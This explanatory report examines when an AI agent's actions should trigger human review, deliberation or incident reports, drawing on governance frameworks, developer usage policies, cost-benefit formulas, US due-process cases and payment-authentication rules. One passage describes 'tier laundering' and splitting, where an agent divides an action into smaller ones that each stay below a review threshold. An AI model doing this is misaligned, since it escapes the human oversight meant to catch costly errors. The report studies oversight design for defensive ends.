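# High-stakes thresholds for AI decisions: when an agent's action calls for human review, deliberation or an incident report

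## What a high-stakes threshold is and who sets it

A high-stakes threshold is a rule that determines when an AI system's action requires a person's review, longer deliberation before the system acts, or a report if something goes wrong. Organisations need such rules because they now let AI systems act where they once let them only advise, and nobody can watch everything these systems do. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) states in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that continuous human oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale.

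Suppose a bank's AI system tells a customer her balance, sends 9,000 dollars from her account to a builder, and refuses another customer a loan. Which of these actions should have waited for a person? The balance query looks harmless, unless the caller is an impostor. The other two are harder to rank, because the customer asked for the transfer, while the refusal may leave the applicant without the car he needs to get to work, even though it moves no money.

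### The terms

The term "AI agent" has no agreed definition, as IMDA acknowledges. Here it means an AI system that carries out steps itself, such as sending a payment or filing a form, rather than only giving advice. Each such step is an action. The stakes of an action are how much is lost, and by whom, if it is wrong. Who bears the loss matters because a bank that counted only its own losses from bad loans would underestimate the harm of wrongful refusals, which falls on applicants.

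A threshold, or trigger, is the condition that moves an action from routine handling to extra safeguards. It applies to the actions of a system already in use. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses a different kind, capability thresholds, which a developer uses to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release.

Enhanced human review is examination by a person who has the time, information and authority to change the outcome. A clerk who must click through hundreds of approvals an hour does not provide it. In software, review usually means suspending the action. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling agents inside companies, the agent initiates an operation, the software holds it, and an approver releases or rejects it. If nobody answers in time, the system cancels the operation or keeps holding it, depending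 on the organisation's settings. Either result amounts to a refusal for a loan applicant whose deadline passes in the meantime.

Deliberation is a required pause before acting, in which the agent reasons further, gathers evidence, seeks a second opinion or waits. It need not involve a person. An incident report is a notice to an authority or a register that a system caused, or nearly caused, a defined harm. It comes too late to change the action it describes, so its value lies in what others learn from it.

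### What stakes are not

The stakes of an action are how much harm a failure would do, which people often confuse with how likely a failure is. IMDA lists access to sensitive data and the power to change records as factors that raise the impact of a failure, and autonomy and task complexity as factors that raise its likelihood. An agent that books meetings from garbled emails may get one in five wrong, but another email fixes the mistake. An agent that sends house buyers' payments to the sellers' lawyers may err only once in a hundred thousand payments, but a family then loses its savings. A rule based only on error rates would send the meeting bookings for human review before the house payments.

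The system's own uncertainty is also a separate matter, since a model can be confident and wrong. For example, an agent may match a refund to the wrong J. Martin with high confidence. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) therefore proposes a ceiling that ignores confidence. Each action *a* has a consequence magnitude *v(a)*, typically in currency, and each agent *s* has a ceiling *κ(s)*. People outside the team that built the agent set and review this ceiling. If *v(a)* exceeds *κ(s)*, the action goes to a human approver. Actions with no price, such as suspending an account, get a score on a severity scale that the institution creates, so the institution must decide what dollar amount to treat as equivalent to a suspended account.

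Reversibility is how easily someone can undo an action. An agent that posts a million dollars to the wrong internal ledger has made a large error, but an accountant can correct it the same afternoon. An email with a misspelt name cannot be recalled, but the mistake hardly matters. IMDA counts reversibility among the factors that determine impact, which is reasonable up to a point, because a loss is smaller if someone can make it good.

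But there is a case for scoring the two separately, as Dayos, an automation company in an IMDA case study, did for its internal IT agent. It assessed each type of support ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The tier that includes password resets and access requests made up 60 per cent of tickets, and the agent handles these without an engineer, subject to biweekly audits of a sample. For another 30 per cent, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the repair. The agent does not touch the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes. Dayos says it automated the first group because errors there do no lasting damage. That seems doubtful for access requests, because an administrator can withdraw access from the wrong person but cannot undo what that person has already read. The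 case study reports a saving of 121,000 dollars a year in licence fees but gives no error rates, so it is evidence that a firm can sort actions this way, but not that Dayos sorted them correctly.

### A tool, a use or an action

A threshold must also specify what it classifies. Stanford University's guidance on AI classifies whole systems. It treats a system as high-risk if it can perform actions that are not easily reversible, or if it is used for admissions screening or human resources. By that test, the bank's agent is high-risk even when it answers a balance query, because it can send money.

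One can instead classify how the agent is used. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) describes four levels of use in credit: an agent may retrieve an applicant's data, recommend terms, issue terms that a person has approved, or approve and deny loans by itself. The same model may be used at every level. A human reviewer still makes the lending decision when the agent only retrieves data, but when the agent decides by itself, the bank must later be able to explain and defend what the agent did.

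A still finer approach is to classify each action. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes an agent that sifts a bank's alerts of suspected financial crime. It may read case data, query transactions, draft a narrative and recommend what to do, but it may not close the case, freeze an account, notify the customer or make a regulatory filing. *Agentic Accountability* generalises the idea by assigning individual actions to four tiers, from full automation to prohibition, according to their stakes and reversibility. In a pilot on 177 incidents from the AI Incident Database, 23 per cent of the incidents that fitted any tier belonged in the prohibited one. The database includes only things that went wrong, so this figure is weak evidence of how often agents attempt such actions.

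The individual action is the natural unit for a threshold because an agent may do a hundred trivial things and one grave one in the same hour. One weakness is that small actions add up. *Agentic Accountability* uses the term "tier laundering" for low-tier actions that combine into a higher-tier outcome. Splitting is the financial version, in which someone divides one action into smaller ones to keep each below the threshold. Banking law calls this structuring. An agent may also split an action without bad intent, for example by issuing nine refunds of 1,000 dollars in the ordinary course of its task.

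The other weakness is that an action's stakes may depend on who later uses the result. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, gives the example of an AI-written summary of an incident report. What looks like a clerical convenience becomes high-stakes if a supervisor reads only the summary before deciding whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety.

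### Four kinds of trigger

An amount trigger is a threshold stated as a sum of money. A bank that set it at 5,000 dollars would hold the transfer to the builder, but one that set it at 10,000 would let it through. Neither trigger would stop the loan refusal, because refusing a loan moves no money.

An effect trigger applies when a decision has a certain kind of effect on a person, such as the loss of a job or a home. Statutory tests for a "consequential decision" take this form. If the listed effects include access to credit, both refusing and granting a loan qualify.

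A refusal-only trigger requires a review when the system would deny or reduce something, but not when it would grant it, so an agent can lend an applicant more than she can repay without a review.

A blanket rule treats every action in a field as high-stakes, whatever its size or effect. At the bank, it would hold even the balance query for review. The policing paper leans towards such a rule for policing, arguing that disputes about exactly where the line should fall are "protracted and ultimately unresolvable".

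A trigger is over-inclusive when it catches actions that did not need the safeguard, and under-inclusive when it misses actions that did. The 5,000-dollar limit is both, because it delays a payment the customer wanted and lets the refusal through without review. How much of either fault to tolerate depends on the burden a review imposes and the harm it prevents.

### Who sets the threshold

Legislatures set some high-stakes thresholds. Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists fields in which AI systems count as high-risk, including employment, creditworthiness, education and the administration of justice. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) stresses that the Act requires oversight by a human who can override the system, and that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, adding a person who cannot in fact overturn the output does not exempt a system from the high-risk class. The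 duties for these fields were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed them until 2 December 2027.

Sector regulators' rules often predate AI agents. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require lenders to give specific reasons for an adverse credit decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this requirement applies whether a person or a machine made the decision. The rule requires an explanation but not a human review, so a bank could comply with it and still let an agent refuse a loan on its own.

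Within those limits, the deploying organisation sets its own thresholds. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) describes what a bank would want: the agent acts alone on reversible, low-stakes matters, people supervise the middle range after the fact, a human validates anything above a threshold, and the agent is barred from some acts.

The developers of the underlying models are the fourth party. Their usage policies set the terms for using their models, and a customer who breaks those terms can lose access. The terms apply across sectors, including those where no statute mentions AI.

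### Four developers' policies compared

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". OpenAI's policy a year earlier referred to high-stakes *decisions*. The new wording explicitly covers transactions and submissions, which suits agents better because a payment is not always a decision about a person.

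Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is the most detailed of the four. It requires a qualified person with authority to change the result to review a high-risk recommendation before anyone relies or acts on it. The individual concerned must also be told that AI was involved. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is narrower. It covers only automated decisions with "a material detrimental impact on individual rights" and calls for "human supervision", which is looser than review. xAI's policy, which now appears as SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), forbids high-stakes automated decisions and states no exception for human review.

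| Developer | Areas named | Condition | Law enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Employment; education; housing; credit and other financial activities; insurance; law; medicine; migration; essential government services; critical infrastructure; safety components of products; national security, intelligence and law enforcement | Human review | Listed, and any use also needs OpenAI's approval |
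| Anthropic | Legal; medical; finance; credit; insurance; housing; employment; education and credentials; healthcare access; public benefits and services; legal status and adjudication | Review by a qualified person, and disclosure | Making or suggesting decisions is forbidden |
| Google | Employment; healthcare; finance; legal; housing; insurance; social welfare (as examples) | Human supervision | Not named |
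| SpaceXSI | Credit; education; employment; housing; insurance; legal; medical (as examples) | Forbidden | Not named |

None of the four states a sum of money, so whether the 9,000-dollar transfer needs review under OpenAI's terms depends on whether it "materially" affects the customer's interests, which a bank will have to decide. The transfer almost certainly does not need review under Anthropic's terms, because their finance entry covers investment recommendations and tax, and Anthropic exempts an agent that only carries out a decision a person has already made.

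The refused loan is the clearer case, though still not entirely clear. OpenAI and Anthropic both require review, and Anthropic requires it for approvals too. But Anthropic exempts models that apply a fixed formula without exercising judgment about the individual, so a lender using one could refuse applicants without a reviewer. Under Google's wording, a lender might argue that nobody has a *right* to a loan. SpaceXSI lists its seemingly absolute ban among ways of breaking laws and regulations, so a customer could argue that it covers only unlawful decisions. SpaceXSI also doesn't explain whether a decision is still "automated" once a banker has signed it.

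Anthropic's policy also exempts some wholly favourable decisions from human review, where the law permits. The exemption covers decisions to pay an insurance claim, approve care that a clinician has ordered, or grant a healthcare service or a public benefit. A partial approval does not count as favourable. The exemption does not apply to decisions about credit, housing or employment.

The sharpest disagreement is over police use. Anthropic prohibits using its models to make or even suggest decisions to investigate, charge, arrest or sentence people, even if a human reviews the output. It does permit police forces to use them for legal research, and it may agree different terms with some government customers. OpenAI decides case by case whether to allow law-enforcement use, and its principles for national security partnerships rule out support for high-stakes decisions without "appropriate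 human judgment and accountability".

Developers can also change these thresholds whenever they choose. Anthropic's *Updating our usage policy* added requirements for high-risk uses, such as healthcare decisions and legal guidance. *Usage policy update* later limited the requirements to consumer-facing uses. The current policy extends them to anyone who uses the models for a high-risk recommendation.

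### Is there a scheme with a figure for each sector?

No published scheme seems to give agents a separate threshold in each sector, such as a sum of money for finance and a blanket rule for the police. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) comes closest. It assesses the risk of examples from finance, education and healthcare, and matches each to a form of oversight based on that risk rather than on the sector. People keep ultimate command of the system, take part in its decisions, or monitor it and step in when needed.

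Other frameworks leave the number open. IMDA gives the example of approval for a payment "above a predefined amount". *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* lists "a high-value financial transaction" among the actions that wait for a person, without specifying an amount. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* leaves calibrating its bank thresholds to future work.

*Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (2026) gives a specific figure, but only for finance. In its research system, software outside the language model escalates any case above $1 million whose risk score exceeds 0.7, and any case with an insider flag regardless of the amount. The $1 million figure is a setting in an experiment on whether hard-coded gates govern a model better than written instructions do, so it is not evidence of where a working bank should set its threshold, let alone a landlord or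 a police force.

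## When a human review is worth its cost

A bank that wants a better-founded figure can work one out from what a review costs and what it is likely to save. Suppose its agent is about to send a payment. Let *p* be the chance that the payment is wrong, *d* the chance that a reviewer would catch and correct a wrong one, and *L* the loss if nobody does. A review then saves *p* × *d* × *L* on average. Its price is *c*, mostly the reviewer's time, plus *w*, the cost of making people wait. So review pays when

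*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + *w*

Dividing both sides by *p* × *d* gives the threshold, which is the loss above which the bank should ask for a review:

*L*\* = (*c* + *w*) / (*p* × *d*)

In a hypothetical case, a review costs 6 dollars, the wait costs nothing, 2 per cent of payments are wrong and reviewers catch 60 per cent of those. The threshold is then 6 / (0.02 × 0.60), or 500 dollars.

| Invented case | *p* | *d* | *c* + *w* | Threshold *L*\* |
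|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 60% | $6 | $500 |
| Hurried reviewers | 2% | 15% | $6 | $2,000 |
| More accurate agent | 0.2% | 60% | $6 | $5,000 |
| Costly wait | 2% | 60% | $18 | $1,500 |

It makes sense to send hurried reviewers fewer payments, because they catch only one error in seven. The bank would do better to pay for slower reviews. If a 12-dollar review caught 60 per cent of errors, the threshold for review would drop from 2,000 dollars to 1,000.

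The loss *L* can be much smaller or larger than the payment. If the bank can recall a 9,000-dollar transfer within the hour, the loss is an hour's inconvenience. A missed 40-dollar insurance premium may leave a family uninsured if their house burns down. An amount trigger uses the size of the payment to estimate the loss, so it works only as well as the two correlate.

### Reviewers who stop correct actions

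Reviewers also make mistakes in the other direction. Let *f* be the chance that a reviewer overturns a correct action, and *M* the loss this causes. Review then pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + *w* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *M*

If reviewers wrongly stop 1 per cent of correct payments, at 100 dollars each, the starting threshold rises only from 500 dollars to about 582. It can rise much more if *M*, the harm from a wrongful stop, grows with the payment, as it might when the money is for a house purchase that then falls through. In the extreme case, a wrongful stop does as much harm as a wrong payment. Of 1,000 payments, 20 are wrong and the reviewer catches 12 of them, but she also stops about 10 of the 980 correct ones. The threshold is then about 2,700 dollars. If she stopped 15 correct payments, review would do net harm at every amount.

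This matters more as agents improve. With an error rate of 0.2 per cent, the same reviewer checking 1,000 payments catches about one wrong payment and still stops about 10 correct ones.

### Chow's rule and learning to defer

The idea behind the formula dates back at least to C. K. Chow's work on machines that read characters. Such a machine must sometimes reject a case, which means handing it on instead of guessing. Chow (1957) gave weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and in 1970 he published what is now called Chow's rule. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general form, in which the machine should reject a case when the expected loss from classifying it reaches the cost of rejection. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through an example with two possible labels. If a rejection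 costs a fifth as much as an error, the machine should choose a label only when its probability exceeds 0.8. This is the formula above with a perfect reviewer and no cost of waiting.

Chow's rule needs the true probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says these are impossible to have in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of case. A bank can do much the same by using audits to estimate *p* for each kind of payment and ignoring the agent's own confidence. If payments to new recipients go wrong 6 per cent of the time, their threshold should be 167 dollars, even if 500 dollars is right for other payments.

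Chow's rule also assigns a fixed loss to rejection, which assumes that whoever takes the case next makes no mistakes or that the loss already includes them. Later work on "learning to defer" drops that assumption and compares the machine's expected loss on a case with that of the particular person who would take it. In the formula, *d* and *f* account for the reviewer's performance. They can differ between reviewers, and a bank can measure both by slipping payments it has already checked into the queue.

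### Too few reviewers

The 6-dollar price applies only when the bank can buy another review, which it can't on a busy afternoon. Suppose 300 payments exceed the 500-dollar threshold and the staff have time to review 100. If the hundredth most valuable review would save 18 dollars on average, a place in the queue is worth 18 dollars, and the threshold for that afternoon is 1,500 dollars. Where reviews differ in length, the bank should rank them by expected saving per minute. A two-minute check that saves 12 dollars should go ahead of a twenty-minute check that saves 40, because it saves 6 dollars a minute rather than 2. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes an earlier model by Pietraszek that includes a capacity limit. It minimises cost while keeping the share of rejected cases below a set value.

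Said (2026), in *Neutralizing Structural Inequality in the Nigerian FinTech Sector*, applies these ideas to fraud checks on the shopkeepers and other agents who act as bank branches in much of Nigeria. He assumes that a missed fraud costs ten times as much as a human intervention, so the model should decide alone only when its confidence is at least 0.90. As the analyst's caseload nears 15 per cent of transactions, the system puts a rising "shadow price" on her time and sends her fewer urban cases. Rural cases are exempt from this rationing because poor mobile coverage causes timeouts and repeated attempts, which a model can easily misclassify as fraud.

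Said's experiment simulated both the transactions and the human reviewers. With reviewers handling 7.2 per cent of transactions, the share of frauds caught rose from 66 to 91 per cent, and the gap in accuracy between rural and other transactions shrank from 19.4 percentage points to 2.9. These results partly reflect the experiment's own assumptions, because the simulated reviewers were set to be highly accurate on rural cases. The ten-to-one ratio is also an assumption, and it is the same for a small withdrawal as for a large transfer. Blacklisted and new accounts go to a supervisor, and if she has no time left, the software refuses them at once. An honest new customer can therefore be refused because the bank is short of staff, and the ratio does not account for this harm.

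### Errors that repeat and errors that ruin

The formula treats errors in different actions as independent. Suppose an agent misreads a fee table and overcharges 10,000 customers by 4 dollars each. No single overcharge is close to 500 dollars, so nobody reviews them, and the customers lose 40,000 dollars in total. The remedy is to apply the formula to the agent's reading of the fee table, since all the overcharges result from it. If there is a 2 per cent chance of a misreading, and a careful check would find it 60 per cent of the time, the check saves 480 dollars on average and is well worth doing if it costs 200 dollars.

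A bank won't foresee every shared cause of error, so it should also review some small actions at random. Twenty of these reviews cost 120 dollars and will almost certainly expose an error that affects every charge. But if an error affects only 2 per cent of charges, the sample has a one-in-three chance of including an affected charge.

When losses are very rare and very large, nobody knows *p*. Consider a payment error that would cost 100 million dollars. If it happens once in a million payments, a review that catches 60 per cent of such errors saves 60 dollars on average, ten times its price. If it happens once in 100 million, the review saves 60 cents on average. A bank whose agent has made 300,000 of these payments without a disaster cannot tell which rate applies, because that record rules out (with 95 per cent confidence) only rates above about one in 100,000.

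Average losses are a poor guide when a single mistake could ruin a bank. A bank can absorb many 500-dollar mistakes and still profit over the years, but losing its capital would put it out of business. That is a good reason to cap the loss an agent can risk without human review, whatever its estimated error rate.

### Losses that money measures badly

Some losses have no accepted price, such as a night in a cell after a mistaken arrest. The formula still works for these because it only requires deciding whether the loss is greater than *L*\*. People can agree that a night in a cell is worse than losing 500 dollars without putting a price on it. Effect triggers rest on the same reasoning, since the losses they list plainly exceed the threshold.

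The shortcut fails when reviews are expensive and errors are rare. If a review costs 100 dollars, one action in 10,000 is wrong, and reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors, a review is worth its cost only when an error would do more than about 1.7 million dollars of harm. People will disagree about whether a wrongful night in a cell is worse than losing that much money, and the formula cannot settle the disagreement.

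The same sum also matters more to some people than to others. A 300-dollar error annoys a customer who has 60,000 dollars but can make one who has 600 miss a rent payment. Economists often assume that the value of money follows the logarithm of wealth, so that losing the same proportion of their money hurts everyone equally. On that assumption, the error hurts the poorer customer about 140 times as much. A bank could allow for this by giving more weight to poorer customers' losses. If it counts each dollar ten times as much for one group, that group's threshold falls from 500 dollars to 50.

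But then the bank will delay more of their payments, and waiting is also harder for people with no savings. In Said's simulation, the rural agents the design protects wait 15 minutes on average, compared with 2.6 for urban agents. Any weight on *L* should therefore apply to *w* as well.

### How much procedure a person is owed

American courts have weighed similar quantities for fifty years when deciding what the government must do before it takes something away from a person. In one case, a man named Eldridge had received Social Security disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency concluded from a questionnaire and medical reports that he was no longer disabled, and the government told him that his payments would end. He could have a full hearing afterwards and receive the missed payments if he won. He argued that the Constitution's guarantee of due process entitled him to the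 hearing first.

Writing for the US Supreme Court in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, Justice Powell (1976) rejected the claim and set out the test that courts still use. A court must consider the private interest at stake, the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away and the probable value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost and burden of those safeguards. The private interest corresponds to *L*, the risk of error to *p*, the value of a further safeguard to *d*, and the burden to *c* and *w*.

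Posner (1982) made the resemblance explicit in *Sutton v. City of Milwaukee*. He described the benefit of a safeguard as the value of the interest multiplied by the probability that an error will destroy it, though he warned that "quantification will rarely be possible". The plaintiffs wanted notice and a hearing before the city towed an illegally parked car. But a driver who gets notice moves the car, so requiring notice would have ended towing. An agent that freezes suspicious payments faces the same problem, because the money may be gone before a reviewer looks. It makes more sense to freeze the payment first and review it soon afterwards, which limits the customer's loss to what she suffers before the review.

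Fifteen years later, in *Van Harken v. City of Chicago*, Posner (1997) did use numbers. Drivers wanted the police officer who wrote a parking ticket to attend the hearing. The average fine was 55 dollars. Posner supposed that hearings without the officer wrongly found 5 per cent of drivers liable, and that the officer's presence would halve this rate. Attendance would then save 55 × 0.05 × 0.50, or 1.38 dollars, per hearing. He estimated that it would take two hours of an officer's time per hearing, or 134,000 hours a year in all, so it would be worthwhile only if an officer's hour cost less than 69 cents. Posner called his calculations "inexact, to say the least", and much of the input is guesswork, but the guesses would have to be very far off to change the result.

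In *Mathews*, the parties' figures for how often the government's decisions were reversed ranged from 3.3 per cent overall to 58.6 per cent for one group of appealed cases. Using these as error rates, with the invented review costs above, would give thresholds of 303 dollars and 17 dollars. A bank that estimates *p* from complaints will have the same problem, because the people who complain are not a random sample. Powell treated both reversal rates and financial cost as relevant but not controlling, so the legal test weighs considerations rather than adding them up.

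The justices also disagreed about *L*. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Court had required a hearing before the government cut off welfare, because a recipient might have nothing to live on while waiting. Powell thought that disabled workers would usually be less desperate, although he accepted that the wait for a decision was more than a year. Justice Brennan, dissenting, called this speculative and pointed to an indication in the case that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that the whole family was sleeping in one bed. A threshold based on the typical loss will always miss some people who, like the Eldridges, lose much more.

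### Objections to the cost-benefit form

Some critics object to the weighing itself. Mashaw, in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, argued that the Court had focused on technique and neglected questions of value, and should have asked which values due process serves. Accuracy is only one candidate. If a review would never change the outcome, *d* is zero and the formula gives the review no worth, yet someone about to lose her benefits may reasonably want a person to hear her out. On the other side, Powell fairly pointed out that money spent on procedure may leave less for other people who deserve help.

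Redish and Marshall (1986), in *Adjudicatory Independence and the Values of Procedural Due Process*, accept some balancing, but only above a fixed floor that includes an independent adjudicator, whatever other safeguards exist. In *Van Harken*, Chicago's hearing officers were private lawyers paid 35 dollars an hour, and the city's Director of Revenue could fire them at will. Posner accepted this partly because the officers were cheap and the fines small. Redish and Marshall would tolerate a risk of bias only where removing it would severely burden the institution, so they would probably have wanted a stronger reason than a saving on wages. For AI agents, a similar floor would mean that certain decisions always get a reviewer who is free to disagree, whatever the cost-benefit calculation shows. The argument is strongest where the organisation that does the calculation bears little of the loss.

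A more practical worry is that the inputs become outdated. *Adaptable Due Process* argues that courts may need to reweigh the *Mathews* factors because American welfare has changed since the 1970s, including through automated decisions that recipients find hard to challenge. A bank that replaces the model behind its agent immediately changes *p*, and perhaps *d* too if the new model's mistakes are harder to spot.

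### A protocol with published numbers

Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, publish the numbers that most frameworks leave blank. They work at the Santander bank's AI Lab, and their protocol decides whether to automate a whole role, such as approving loans, and not whether to review a single action. Automation must first promise a net benefit of at least 15 per cent, or a person keeps the job. The role then gets four scores between 0 and 1:

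- loss of unwritten know-how: at 0.70 or above, a person keeps the job;
- loss of resilience when systems fail: at 0.70 or above, a person keeps the job;
- regulatory exposure: at 0.70 or above, the AI acts and a person supervises;
- loss of trust: at 0.70 or above, the AI assists and a person decides.

A role that passes every gate must also have a weighted average below 0.60, or it too gets a human supervisor.

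The paper acknowledges that its weights and thresholds came from a consensus inside the lab, not from data on how automated roles turned out. It also cites the EU's AI Act and European Banking Authority guidelines as a regulatory basis for 0.70, but a legal duty to have human oversight doesn't determine a number on a scale the lab invented.

The basis for 0.60 is weaker still. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues say they calibrated it against their four worked examples, but three of those fail an earlier gate and never receive an average. The fourth, invoice entry, scores 0.10, so a cut-off of 0.20 or 0.90 would have fitted the examples equally well. In their sensitivity test, none of the four results changes when the deciding threshold rises by 14 per cent. This is mildly reassuring, since the three failing roles score between 0.80 and 0.83 and are not borderline. But the test does not vary the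 subjective ratings that go into the scores, and they concede that two analysts could plausibly differ on those ratings.

Because the formulas are public, anyone can check how each input affects the score. In one example, a British loan-approval role scores 0.85 for regulatory exposure and so gets a human supervisor. One input is whether the law requires human involvement. If that answer is changed to "no" and everything else stays the same, the score falls to 0.68, which passes the gate. The gate measures the bank's exposure to its regulators, which is sensible for a bank to know. It doesn't measure *L*, because an applicant whom the system wrongly refuses loses just as much either way.

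The protocol addresses the build-up of small decisions by giving a warning when automated steps take up at least 80 per cent of the time in a process, even if each step passed on its own. A human step that a regulator requires cancels the warning, but an equally careful one that the bank chose does not. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues are comparing the protocol's verdicts with past automation decisions whose outcomes are known, but they have no results yet.

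## Finance and credit: triggers set by amount and triggers set by refusal

Payment law has thresholds tied to measured results, which the Santander protocol lacks. In the European Union, a bank or other payment provider must normally confirm a customer's identity with two independent proofs, such as a password and a code from her phone, before it makes an electronic payment. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lists the payments for which a provider may skip this check, known as strong customer authentication.

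Authentication is an extra safeguard that takes time and loses sales, and the law requires it only for payments that carry enough risk. This makes it a good test of how amount triggers work on a large scale, even though nobody at the bank reviews the payment.

### A ceiling that rises as fraud falls

The most flexible exemption covers remote payments, such as online purchases. A provider may skip authentication if the payment is below a ceiling, the provider's fraud rate is low enough for that ceiling, and a real-time check finds no warning signs, such as malware or an unusual location. Providers with lower fraud rates have higher ceilings. Multiplying the ceiling by the fraud rate gives the average amount of fraud to expect from a payment at the ceiling.

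| Ceiling per payment | Highest fraud rate, cards | Expected fraud at the ceiling | Highest fraud rate, credit transfers | Expected fraud at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 13 cents | 0.015% | 1.5 cents |
| €250 | 0.06% | 15 cents | 0.01% | 2.5 cents |
| €500 | 0.01% | 5 cents | 0.005% | 2.5 cents |

For cards, the expected fraud never exceeds 15 cents per payment. This roughly matches the formula for when a review is worthwhile, in which a lower error rate justifies a higher threshold. But at the lowest fraud rate, the regulation sets a stricter ceiling than the formula requires. A provider that cut its card fraud from 0.13 to 0.01 per cent could have a ceiling of 1,300 euros and still expect only 13 cents of fraud on a payment of that size, yet the regulation limits it to 500 euros. Some extra caution makes sense, because a few months of low fraud are weak evidence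 about rare, large thefts.

The 15 cents is an average, and it depends on how the provider calculates its fraud rate. The regulation divides the value of fraudulent remote payments by the value of all remote payments of the same type over 90 days, including those the provider authenticated. Suppose a provider handles 100 million euros of card payments, of which 60,000 euros are fraudulent. Its rate is 0.06 per cent, so it qualifies for the 250-euro ceiling. If all the fraud is in the 20 million euros it let through without authentication, the rate for those payments is 0.3 per cent, and the expected fraud on an unauthenticated 250-euro payment is 75 cents. The provider must record fraud separately for each exemption and show the figures to its regulator on request, but its right to the exemption depends on the overall rate.

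A provider must tell its regulator immediately if its fraud rate exceeds the limit, and it must stop using the exemption in that range after two consecutive quarters over the limit. It can resume once its rate has been within the limit for one quarter and it has given the regulator evidence of this. Auditors check the calculation every year, and the auditor must be external in the first year and at least every three years after that.

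A bank could apply the same principle to its AI agent, starting with a low limit and raising it as the agent's record improves. But a good record takes a long time to establish. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.13 per cent of the agent's payments are wrong, the bank would need about 2,300 payments in a row without an error. For 0.01 per cent, it would need about 30,000. If the bank replaced the model, it would have to return to the low limit and start again.

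The European Union is replacing the law behind these rules. Member states' ambassadors approved the agreed package on 22 April 2026 (Agence Europe, *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). According to Mondaq's *EU reaches compromise on PSD3 and PSR*, the new text keeps strong authentication and gives more detail on the exemptions for low-risk and low-value payments. Sartor and Orban (2026), in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, expect publication in the second half of 2026, new technical standards a year after the regulation enters into force, and compliance in the first half of 2028. Those standards may change the ceilings in the table.

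### Britain drops its cap

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, removed the fixed limits on contactless card payments in shops on 19 March 2026, according to Retail Systems' *Contactless card limits scrapped*. All these limits applied to payments without a PIN. A customer could tap for up to 100 pounds at a time, within a limit of 300 pounds in total or five taps in a row, according to Linklaters' *FCA suggests relaxing contactless payment limits*.

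A provider may now skip the PIN if it has reasonably assessed the payment as low-risk. Lewis Silkin's *Contactless payments FCA updates payments services approach document* (2026) explains that the provider may consider the amount, the running total and the number of taps since the last PIN, along with the customer's habits and location. Providers can still set their own limits. They should also monitor their fraud rate, because a significant rise could mean that they are skipping the PIN for payments that do not qualify. Unlike the European rules for online payments, the guidance as Lewis Silkin summarises it does not tie specific payment limits to specific fraud rates.

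The case for relaxing the cap rests partly on low fraud. The FCA's *Proposed contactless changes could increase convenience for consumers* cites an industry estimate of about 1.3 pence of fraud per 100 pounds of contactless spending, compared with 6 pence for all unauthorised fraud. But the contactless estimate comes from a period when the cap limited what a thief could take. A thief who manages three taps before the owner blocks the card gets at most 300 pounds under a 100-pound cap, but up to 1,200 under a 400-pound one. The old fraud rate is therefore a poor guide to fraud under a much higher limit, and a bank would do better to raise its limit in steps and measure the fraud after each one. The FCA expects most firms to keep their existing limits for the foreseeable future, according to its *Greater flexibility to be given for setting future contactless limits*.

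### India's limits for recurring payments

Recurring payments are closer to what people want from an AI agent, because the customer gives permission once and later payments go out without her. The European regulation requires authentication when she sets up a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee, and lets the provider skip it for the rest of the series. It sets no ceiling, presumably because neither the payee nor the amount can change.

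In India, recurring card payments can vary in amount. The Reserve Bank of India requires an extra authentication step when a customer sets one up, and again for any later payment above a ceiling. It raised the ceiling from 5,000 to 15,000 rupees in 2022, and in December 2023 raised it to 100,000 rupees for insurance premiums, mutual fund subscriptions and credit card bills. Paying these late can be costly, so there is a good case for letting them through more easily.

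The Reserve Bank also requires the card issuer to notify the customer at least 24 hours before each payment, so she can stop it. This waiting period gives her time to deliberate and costs the bank very little. It suits an agent that pays regular bills but would be useless for one that buys concert tickets.

### The 10,000-dollar cash report

The best-known amount trigger in American finance is the rule that banks must report cash transactions of more than 10,000 dollars to the Treasury. The rule dates from 1972 regulations under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, and the threshold has not been adjusted for inflation. Consumer prices have risen nearly eightfold since then, so an equivalent threshold would now be close to 80,000 dollars. Banks file about 20 million of these reports a year.

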